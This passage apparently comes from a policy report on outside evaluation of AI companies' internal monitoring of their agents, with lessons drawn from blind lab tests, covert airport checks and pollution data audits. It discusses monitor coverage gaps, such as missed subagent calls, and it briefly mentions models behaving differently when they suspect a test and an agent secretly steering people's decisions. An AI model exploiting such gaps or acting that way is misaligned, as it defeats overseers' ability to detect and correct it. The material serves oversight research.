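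The public report did not need the companies' approval, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. If companies with poor results were more likely to withdraw, the published results would make the industry look better than it is.

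METR is unusually frank about how these terms affected its report. It depends on good relationships with the companies, so it contested few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between participants. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The report is therefore better evidence that the risks it describes exist than that there are no others.

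### Duration, timing and notice

A fixed assessment period, such as the three weeks at Anthropic, lets both sides plan their staff time. But evaluators have to agree to the length before they understand the system, and they may run out of time just as they find something. A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have completed a list of tests, although the two sides may disagree about when the tests are complete.

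Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because companies often change their monitoring. US regulators already do this in other industries, with at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at banks with assets over $500 billion. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they assess. Their organisation can reduce this risk by rotating them and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

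If evaluators can't be on site permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. If the company decides, it may invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Visits can also follow a serious incident or a big jump in what the models can do, but evaluators may have to rely on the company to tell them about either.

Unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and restaurant kitchens. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to vet the visitors and prepare secure laptops. Another advantage of continuous assessment is that an evaluator already working on site can ask to see that morning's flags without notice.

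### Who controls the findings

Evaluators and companies have argued most about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

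Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have that right in the monitoring exercise that summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

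Some redaction is reasonable because a detailed account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. Amodei's proposal would let a company remove material that is legally privileged, confidential to others, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The commercial category could be broad, since a company about to sell shares might consider an embarrassing coverage figure commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They recommend a detailed public report at least every three months.

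An evaluator who finds something serious also needs to know whom to tell. METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this, although the company acted quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person's response is inadequate, the evaluator should be able to go to the board or a similar body and, in the most serious cases, to a government. Without such a route, an evaluator who finds that nobody reviews urgent flags at night could report it to the review team's manager and have no one else to tell if nothing changes.

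### The companies' concerns

The companies' main worry is that evaluators will learn valuable secrets and take them to a rival. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

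Working on site reduces some of this risk because the material can stay on company devices. Contracts can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, as US law does for some senior bank examiners who want to work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under such a restriction may in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

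Companies also worry about liability. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Evaluators can agree to warn the company of any legal demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. But no agreement can remove the risk that evaluators will find something embarrassing, because the assessment is meant to find problems.

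The staff time that assessments take is easier to defend. Engineers have to explain their systems, and tests on live monitors can set off false alarms. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would help. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented even one such incident could easily pay for itself. A shortage of qualified evaluators may limit assessments more than a lack of money.

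### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 has the most direct audit requirement among the measures Charnock and colleagues discuss. Large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. How much these audits reveal about monitoring will probably depend on how specific each framework is, since a company that promises only "appropriate monitoring" could pass with a weak system.

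The EU's code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, which is different from inspecting the monitoring of agents inside the company. The code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that internal auditors could provide this assurance. They report directly to the board and could test whether logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice. They could also keep checking between outside assessments, though they are not outsiders themselves.

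A bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) supported it in August in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That claim is a little too strong for OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it first. It fits Anthropic's case better, because the company found its three incidents months later, while searching its own records.

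### What the companies have promised

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside review team ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outsiders employee-like access. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work.

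Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Many of the details were still being worked out, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and an October report by Reuters. Anthropic is paying for the work directly but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a public letter, more than 100 researchers asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture helps clients adopt AI, so whether it meets this condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

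METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it free use of their models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine monitoring and alignment, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to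 undermine human control and whether anyone would detect it.

These terms give Apollo less access than an employee has. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

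The restriction on staff matters for monitoring because the people who know which alerts their team ignores are often not the ones a company would put forward for an interview. However, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The last point seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

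As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced the start of a continuous assessment of its monitoring. Anthropic has promised one and named an evaluator, while OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's projects as pilots. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027.

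## Unannounced tests and planted cases

Reading a monitor's flags, even from inside the company, can't reveal the incidents it missed. A tester who creates an incident knows it happened and can see whether anyone reports it. Researchers have tested drug laboratories and methane detectors this way, and government auditors have tried to carry fake bombs through airport checkpoints.

### How the method works

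A planted case is an artificial incident that a tester puts into a live system without its staff knowing. The tester first writes down the correct response, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards, and then inserts the case where a real one would enter. Some cases should be harmless, because otherwise a system that raised an alarm at everything would get a perfect score.

Someone senior usually has to approve the test, but the people whose work it measures must not know when it will happen. An operator and an outside tester might agree that 200 harmful cases will arrive sometime in the next six months. Staff can't prepare for that as they can for a national alert test, whose date and hour everyone knows.

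The tester then counts how many cases are left after each stage. The results might look like this:

| Stage | Cases left | Share that passed this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| Fell within the activity the monitor reads | 180 | 90% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 153 | 85% |
| Reached a human reviewer | 92 | 60% |
| Escalated to someone with authority | 69 | 75% |
| Escalated in time to act | 62 | 90% |

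Only 31% of the planted cases led to a timely warning, and the biggest loss came between the monitor and the reviewers. Because the same cases go through every stage, this figure also includes losses between stages, which tests of individual stages, such as BioWatch's chamber trials, can miss.

### Laboratories that did not know they were being tested

In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone, of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), published a study of 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics treat heroin addiction and need to know whether patients are taking their methadone and avoiding other drugs. The researchers sent the laboratories some samples openly as tests and disguised hundreds of others as ordinary patient specimens.

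On the open tests, the laboratories were right 98% of the time on average, and the worst scored 76%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986). On the disguised samples, the average fell to 69% and the worst laboratory scored 11%. The average error rate was about 15 times as high when the laboratories did not know they were being tested. Only six of the 13 laboratories detected methadone acceptably, although it was the drug their customers most needed them to find. Only one or two detected each of the other drugs acceptably. Some laboratories also reported drugs that were not there, and the worst reported methadone in 66% of the samples that contained none.

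The laboratories had the same equipment for both kinds of sample, so they could evidently do better work than they usually did. Emil deVera, a toxicologist at California's health department, told the newspaper that a laboratory with a "hotshot chemist" will give that person the test samples. The open test then measures how well the best chemist does when being careful, even though whoever is on shift tests patients' samples.

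Open tests can also overstate a laboratory's performance because their samples are easier. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on crime laboratories, notes that commercial test samples differ from real casework in their packaging and paperwork, and that researchers have found many of them too easy. A gap between open and blind scores could therefore come from easier samples, extra care or both. The CDC separated the two in the 1970s by sending laboratories identical samples both openly and blind, so that easier samples could not explain a difference in results. Most laboratories did acceptably when they knew the samples were tests, but many did poorly when the same samples arrived as patients' specimens.

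Hansen and colleagues did their fieldwork in 1981, and the drug-testing industry objected that the results were out of date by the time people were quoting them. Peter Bensinger, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who had become a drug-testing consultant, said laboratories had since become more careful about confirming positive results and keeping specimens from being switched. Boone agreed that they had improved but said nobody had current data. It would be wrong to assume that any laboratory today makes errors 31% of the time, but new open-test scores from a laboratory do not really answer the study.

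Blind tests are also rare. Of 35 companies that the Los Angeles Times contacted, only two sent their drug-testing laboratories disguised samples. One reason is the work involved. To test a crime laboratory this way, a tester has to invent a crime, make convincing evidence and persuade a police force to submit it. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, estimated that a blind DNA test costs between 7 and 50 times as much as a declared one. In their first round of ten tests, one laboratory recognised the case as a test and two others never completed theirs, one because of a backlog that would also have delayed a real case and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police.

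A laboratory can reduce the cost by running its own programme. The Houston Forensic Science Center sends its analysts blind cases in fields ranging from toxicology to fingerprints. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the centre first studied how evidence normally arrives in each field, so that the artificial cases would arrive the same way. An outsider has to trust the centre to make the cases hard enough, but can at least ask for the results.

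### Covert tests at airports

In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to take weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints. Screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed 67 of the 70 tests, officials told ABC News. In one test, screeners stopped a tester after he set off a metal detector, but did not find the fake explosive taped to his back. Testing the metal detector alone would not have revealed this failure.

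The department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, could not discuss the number because the detailed results were secret. But in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, he told senators that the tests took place at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them (Roth, 2015). They covered the whole checkpoint, and the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. He also said that the testers were auditors with no special training. This weakens the objection that only an expert could have got through, although airport security auditors may still know more about checkpoints than most travellers.

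Seventy tests are enough to show a failure this bad. If the tests were independent, the true share of such items that screeners caught was probably between 1% and 12%. The chance of catching a real attacker is a different figure, because it also depends on what the attacker carries and how well it is hidden. Outsiders do not know how difficult the 70 tests were, and keeping that secret is reasonable because the details would help someone planning an attack.

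The TSA also ran its own covert tests, and its screeners did much better on them. When the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, the screeners did worse. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the TSA decided its earlier results were unreliable and probably too high. Part of the problem was finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise, which is hard at a small airport where everyone knows everyone. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* quotes the auditors' finding that officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding such testers. Some used new employees, and others borrowed staff from the FBI or the National Guard.

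Problems found by tests also have to be fixed. TSA headquarters made recommendations after its own tests, but did not require airports to follow them or check whether they had. The response to the inspector general's tests was more serious. According to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the department and the TSA drew up 22 major corrective actions, though 21 of the 22 recommendations were still open nine months after the audit. When the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017, the failure rate was around 80%, according to a source quoted by ABC News and cited in International Airport Review. That would still be poor, but it would mean catching about one item in five, up from one in 23. The number of tests in 2017 is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement could be chance.

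### Threat images in live X-ray screening

Seventy covert tests spread across a country show almost nothing about any one screener. Many airports therefore also use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether it had added an image. The screener then checks the bag again without the added image.

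In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared the two methods at a European airport. Over four years, the machines added images to 2.9% of bags, producing about 1.2 million results from 728 screeners. The researchers also had results from about 1,190 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected images, rising to around 90% over the period.

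Unrealistic images probably explain part of the gap, since spotting an image because it looks fake doesn't show that a screener would spot a real weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate images from a live system. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws, showed an unlikely scene, or both. In one example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would put it.

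Despite this, screeners who did well on the projected images also tended to do well in the covert tests. When a screener's image score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher. The images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following one airport over time, but a score of 90% does not mean that screeners would stop 90% of real weapons. At first, about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but by the last six months it took 189 because most scores had bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when that happens.

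The difficulty of a covert test matters even more than the choice of screener. The airport rated each test's difficulty on a three-point scale. In the researchers' model, an average screener looking for a gun in a bag at one type of checkpoint would succeed in about 82% of the easiest tests, 61% of the middle ones and 35% of the hardest. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because the airport's staff reviewed each rating after they knew the result. An airport could still raise its average just by choosing easier hiding places, so the 79% here and the 4% in the United States can't fairly be used to compare the two countries' screeners.

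Projected images also change the performance they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener might otherwise go a whole career without seeing a bomb. Frequent artificial threats and instant feedback keep screeners alert, which is a good reason to use the system, but the scores apply only while it is running. Airports still need covert tests because a projected image cannot test whether the next officer searches the bag properly.

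### Methane leaks of different sizes

A methane detector will usually find a huge leak and miss a tiny one, so a detection rate means little unless the operator states the size of the leaks. Researchers measure how detection varies with leak size by releasing gas through a meter at a test site. They vary the release rate and location, and include periods with no release. The companies being tested know that a trial is under way but not when gas will be released or how much, so the trials are blind but not completely unannounced.

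For each release, the researchers record whether the detector reported it. They then fit a curve that gives the probability of detection, P, for a leak of size Q. A common choice is the logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(Q) = 1 / (1 + (Q₅₀ / Q)ᵏ)

Here Q₅₀ is the leak size that the detector finds half the time, and k is how steeply the chance of detection rises with leak size. If Q₅₀ is 2 kilograms an hour and k is 2, the detector finds 20% of leaks of 1 kilogram an hour, 50% of leaks of 2, 90% of leaks of 6 and 99% of leaks of 20. An operator can then make a precise claim, such as a 90% chance of detecting a leak of 6 kilograms an hour.

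The curve also shows how much the average detection rate depends on the mix of leaks. If a gas field had 100 leaks of 1 kilogram an hour, ten of 6 and one of 20, the same detector would find about 30 of the 111 leaks, or 27%, but those 30 would account for 52% of the escaping gas. For the climate, the share of gas detected matters more than the share of leaks, but the reverse is true for a worker standing next to a small leak.

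*Performance of Continuous Emission Monitoring Solutions under a Single-Blind Controlled Testing Protocol* (Bell, Ilonze and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of eleven systems that monitor a site continuously. The leak rate that a system would detect 90% of the time ranged from 3 to 30 kilograms an hour. The largest release in the trial was only 6.4 kilograms an hour, so any higher figures are extrapolations that another trial would need to confirm. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 79%, so a buyer who looked only at sensitivity might choose a system that sends repair crews to leaks that do not exist.

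In a trial of methane-detecting satellites, Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) released between 0.2 and 7.2 tonnes of methane an hour in a desert, and five teams of analysts correctly identified 71% of the emissions. The teams knew which patch of desert to examine, which made the task easier than finding a leak somewhere in a whole gas region on a day when no satellite is scheduled to look there. A stricter trial would release gas during an ordinary survey without telling the contractor.

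### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose that a system misses a share m of all cases like the planted ones. If the cases are independent, the probability that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small m the natural logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m. A system that catches 30 out of 30 cases could therefore be missing about 10% of cases, and one that catches 300 out of 300 could be missing about 1%.

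To support a claim at 95% confidence, a tester needs at least this many cases:

| Claimed detection probability | Cases needed if the system misses none | Cases needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These numbers are optimistic for the operator, because a system that detects exactly 99% of cases would pass the 299-case test, which allows no misses, only about one time in 20. A system that detects 99.9% would pass it 74% of the time, and would pass the longer test, with 473 cases and at most one miss, 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two tests in advance. Starting with 299 cases and adding more after a miss until the total looks acceptable is a more lenient test than the table assumes.

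The cases must also differ from each other. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and slightly rewords each one to make ten versions, the system may catch or miss all ten together. The 300 cases then provide little more evidence than 30 would. A claim about one kind of incident also needs enough cases of that kind. A system that catches all 300 cases, 30 from each of ten kinds, could still miss 10% of incidents of any one kind.

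Planting more cases cannot make up for choosing them poorly. The 3/n rule applies only to incidents like the ones the tester planted, so 3,000 easy cases would give a precise estimate for easy cases but would not show how a system handles hard ones.

### Planted transcripts in AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already use artificial transcripts, written to look as if an AI agent had done something harmful, to test the monitors that watch their agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines what the two companies publish about these tests and concludes that it does not let outsiders judge how well the monitoring works overall. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

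The main gap is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the artificial transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones would get past the later filters to a person. Suppose Anthropic planted 300 transcripts in one week and its monitor flagged 87% of them, the best rate it reported on its hard test cases. Those 261 flags would be among roughly 100,000, of which people read about 50. If the filters chose at random, there would be only about a 12% chance that a person saw any of the 261. The filters are presumably far better than that, but outsiders have no measurement of how much better.

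GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model output that monitors read, for each type of deployment
- the share of artificial attack transcripts that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks that would be escalated, provided that attacks are no more common in unmonitored activity than in monitored activity.

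Coverage needs its own figure because many tests don't measure it. A tester who hands a transcript directly to the monitor learns whether the monitor would flag it, but not whether the monitor would have received it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found Anthropic's monitoring entirely missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. That gap would not have lowered the detection rate in a direct test. A tester can find such gaps by inserting a harmless marked record where each kind of agent produces its logs and checking whether it reaches the monitor.

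Planted cases also give more accurate response times than most real incidents, because the tester knows exactly when each case began. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to estimate when individual actions took place. Testers could plant some cases on a Sunday night, and a few dozen at once to see how much the reviewers slow down.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose testing monitors and human reviewers together and reporting a single figure, the share of planted flaws that neither caught. A tester would plant these flaws, such as a change to a program that secretly gives an intruder access, across all the work that agents do. Apollo has run outside tests of this kind on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by adding failures of varying severity to records of real agents' work. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers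 who back them up. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

The same method can test whether people really make the decisions that a company reserves for them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals from AI agents, for example to start a large training run, and counting how many the responsible staff reject. A human signature on a decision is weak evidence that a person thought it through, since in a trial they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour 86% of the time.

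Testing human reviewers takes time, however. If Anthropic's reviewers spent a tenth of their effort on planted cases, they would see about five a week. Showing that they recognise 90% of serious cases would take at least six weeks, showing 95% would take at least twelve, and showing 99% would take more than a year. By then the company would probably have changed its monitors, its agents and some of its staff. Outsiders should therefore be sceptical of any very high figure for human review, but they can reasonably ask for a modest one with the date of the test.

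### Realistic cases

GovAI's last recommendation is that artificial attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might carry out. Companies have few real examples to copy, and only ones that somebody noticed. Planted transcripts based on employees' reports would share the weakness GovAI sees in OpenAI's comparison with such reports, since people may report only the obvious cases.

Before relying on the results, testers can check realism by mixing planted transcripts with ordinary ones and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the artificial ones, as Riz à Porta and colleagues asked airport screeners about X-ray images. If reviewers can tell the difference for reasons unrelated to the harmful act, the monitor's score will be too high. The airport study also suggests a compromise. A company could run thousands of easily produced artificial transcripts to track changes over time, and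 a small number of carefully made ones to learn how much the easily produced ones overstate the monitor's performance.

Publishing results by difficulty, as methane researchers do, would also help. There is no natural unit for how hard a harmful action is to notice, but a company can sort its cases into difficulty levels and report results for each level. Anthropic has done something close to this by reporting separate scores for the same 20 cases with different amounts of harmless activity around them. With only 20 cases, though, even a perfect score would have been consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 14%.

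### Leaks and false alarms

Staff who learn about a test in advance will usually do better, so testers need to check whether it stayed secret. They can ask staff afterwards which cases they suspected, although staff may overestimate how many they spotted. A more reliable check is to compare the results with those of a second test run by people the staff don't know, as the TSA did. Random timing also helps, because staff soon learn to expect a test that always comes in the last week of the quarter. Some leaks are probably unavoidable. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The results therefore plausibly overstate how often real incidents are detected, which makes a poor result more convincing than a good one.

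The opposite danger is that somebody mistakes a test for a real event. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, but officers who checked the satellites and radars found no sign of missiles. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system. In response, NORAD built a separate site for developing and testing software.

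Two more false alerts in June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to check that its communication lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty computer chip changed some of the zeros. According to GAO, NORAD then changed the format of the line checks and added a check for errors in outgoing messages.

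Moving tests to a separate site removes this danger, but the tests no longer show what the live system would do. Software that could crash the warning system should still be tested on the separate site. For planted cases, a better solution is a sealed register of every case, held by someone outside the review team who is always on call. When a reviewer escalates a planted case, the register holder reveals the test before anyone shuts down a real project or calls the police. Threat image projection reveals the test automatically as soon as the screener presses the button.

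Artificial records also need to be removed after a test. Peterson and Gaensslen's blind tests included a certificate that the laboratory had removed the invented DNA profile from its database, where it might have confused a real investigation. At an AI company, a planted transcript left in the logs could end up in the training data for the next monitor or inflate the incident count the company reports to a regulator.

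Planted cases can also teach staff to expect tests. If nine out of ten alarming cases turn out to be planted, a reviewer may start waiting to be told that a case is a test. Testers can plant few cases and wait until the reviewer has made a decision before revealing that a case was planted. They should also track how quickly reviewers respond. If the average time to escalate a serious case rises from 10 minutes to 40 over a year of testing, the tests may be making the monitoring worse.

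## Independent measurement of what a system missed

Planted cases can only test for incidents a tester thought of. To find real incidents a system missed, an outsider needs a second record of the same events, made by someone the operator does not control. The best-studied examples come from air pollution monitoring, because anyone can put an instrument on a roof and because satellites observe the air on days when official monitors are off.

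### The monitor on the embassy roof

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings from its own air monitor on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Beijing's environmental bureau published a daily index that depended mostly on PM10, which includes larger particles. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the number of such days affected officials' performance ratings.

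Andrews found in *Beijing's hazardous blue sky* that officials had reported good or excellent air nearly 80% of the time over two years, while the embassy's monitor showed unhealthy air on more than 80% of days. *Growing brouhaha over Beijing's air quality*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Sunday when the embassy's reading was "beyond index" and the city called the pollution "light".

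These contrasts exaggerate the disagreement. The two sides measured different particles, and the American scale was much stricter, so both could honestly describe the same air in very different words. Dialogue Earth's *The diplomacy of air pollution* adds that hourly readings include short peaks that a daily average smooths out. A fairer test is to look for a pattern that honestly reported readings would not produce on either scale.

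Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, found such a pattern at the blue-sky line. Until the end of 2012, the city reported far too many days at or just below 100 and surprisingly few just above it. The embassy's readings had no such gap. This counts against the most obvious innocent explanation, that the city banned some cars or closed factories on borderline days, because cleaner air would have changed the embassy's readings too.

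Stoerk also used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many large sets of natural measurements:

Share of numbers beginning with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law suits this case because changing an index of 103 to 98 replaces a leading 1 with a 9. The official data fitted the law poorly through 2012 and closely afterward, while the embassy's data fitted it well throughout. Stoerk concludes that the misreporting probably stopped.

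There is some doubt about that conclusion because the fit improved when the city introduced a new index that included PM2.5, and the new formula could account for part of the improvement. Both tests are also designed to detect days moved across the threshold, so they might have missed it if officials had cut every reading by a tenth.

Officials can also lower a city's average without changing any reading, by choosing where to measure. Andrews says in *Battle of the blue skies* that in 2006 the bureau stopped using its two most polluted stations to calculate the city's figures and added three sites further from roads. A senior official denied that the bureau had dropped the two stations. Wei Fusheng, a former chief engineer at China's national monitoring centre, said such changes could be innocent because the city was spreading into the suburbs and a station should normally be 50 to 100 metres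 from a road so that passing traffic does not dominate its readings. Both reasons may be sound, but the city's averages from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Bunching below a threshold

Few Chinese cities had an embassy monitor, so *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for signs of manipulation in the official data alone. It used confidential daily measurements from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. These included the actual concentrations, which matter because the formula that converts a concentration into an index can create a jump at 100 even in unmanipulated data.

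The test compares how common readings are immediately on either side of the blue-sky line:

θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

Here f₊ is the density of readings just above the line and f₋ is the density just below it. If a narrow band below the line contains 60 days and an equally narrow band above it contains 40, θ is roughly ln(40/60), or −0.41. The full test fits a curve on each side, so that an ordinary downward slope does not look like a jump, and then checks whether chance could explain the difference.

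For PM10, the test flagged 61 cities, or 55% of the sample, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. It would have flagged about six by chance alone. For sulphur dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky, the test flagged only 23% of cities. Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at made-up thresholds, where officials had nothing to gain, and found no real sign of a jump.

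A sharp break at the line suggests that someone adjusted the numbers. Some local governments did shut factories temporarily to reach their targets, which would produce more days below the line, but nobody can control a city's air precisely enough to turn every 101 into a 99. The adjustment didn't necessarily involve inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid particle readings a day, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

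Ghanem and Zhang then compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather. Suspicious differences appeared mostly when visibility was good and the wind was weak. Residents have less reason to doubt a good reading when the air looks clear, and a city cannot count on weak wind to blow the pollution away.

A break of this kind, like the cluster just below the limit in the Gujarat audits, can show that readings are suspicious but not what the true readings were.

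### What happened when the stations became automatic

China later replaced its manual reporting with automatic monitoring, and different cities switched on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used those dates to estimate how much the old system understated pollution. For each of 654 comparisons, it measured the jump in reported PM10 on the day of the switch. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly on that day.

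Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher, so the old figures had typically been only about three-quarters of the new ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been taking too few precautions because they believed the old figures.

The cities switched to automated monitoring on different days, so a national event such as a cold winter cannot easily explain the jump. Greenstone and colleagues also found no matching jump in satellite readings, so the air had probably not become dirtier. But automation replaced the equipment as well as the people handling the data, so some of the 35% may come from poor manual measurement rather than dishonesty, though the cause makes no difference to someone deciding whether to wear a mask.

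### The embassy comparison after the reforms

From 2015, hourly readings went straight from local stations to China's national ministry. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, checked whether local officials had found other ways to hide pollution. They compared official PM2.5 readings with those from US diplomatic buildings in five cities from January 2015 to June 2017. For each city, they estimated the usual relationship between the two sets of readings and flagged the hours when the readings departed from it by more than chance would normally explain.

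The threshold was set so that chance would flag about 1,012 of the 101,245 hours, but it flagged 1,390. In 68% of the flagged hours, the official stations read lower than the embassy's reading implied. Four of the five cities had more flagged hours than expected, and Shanghai had slightly fewer.

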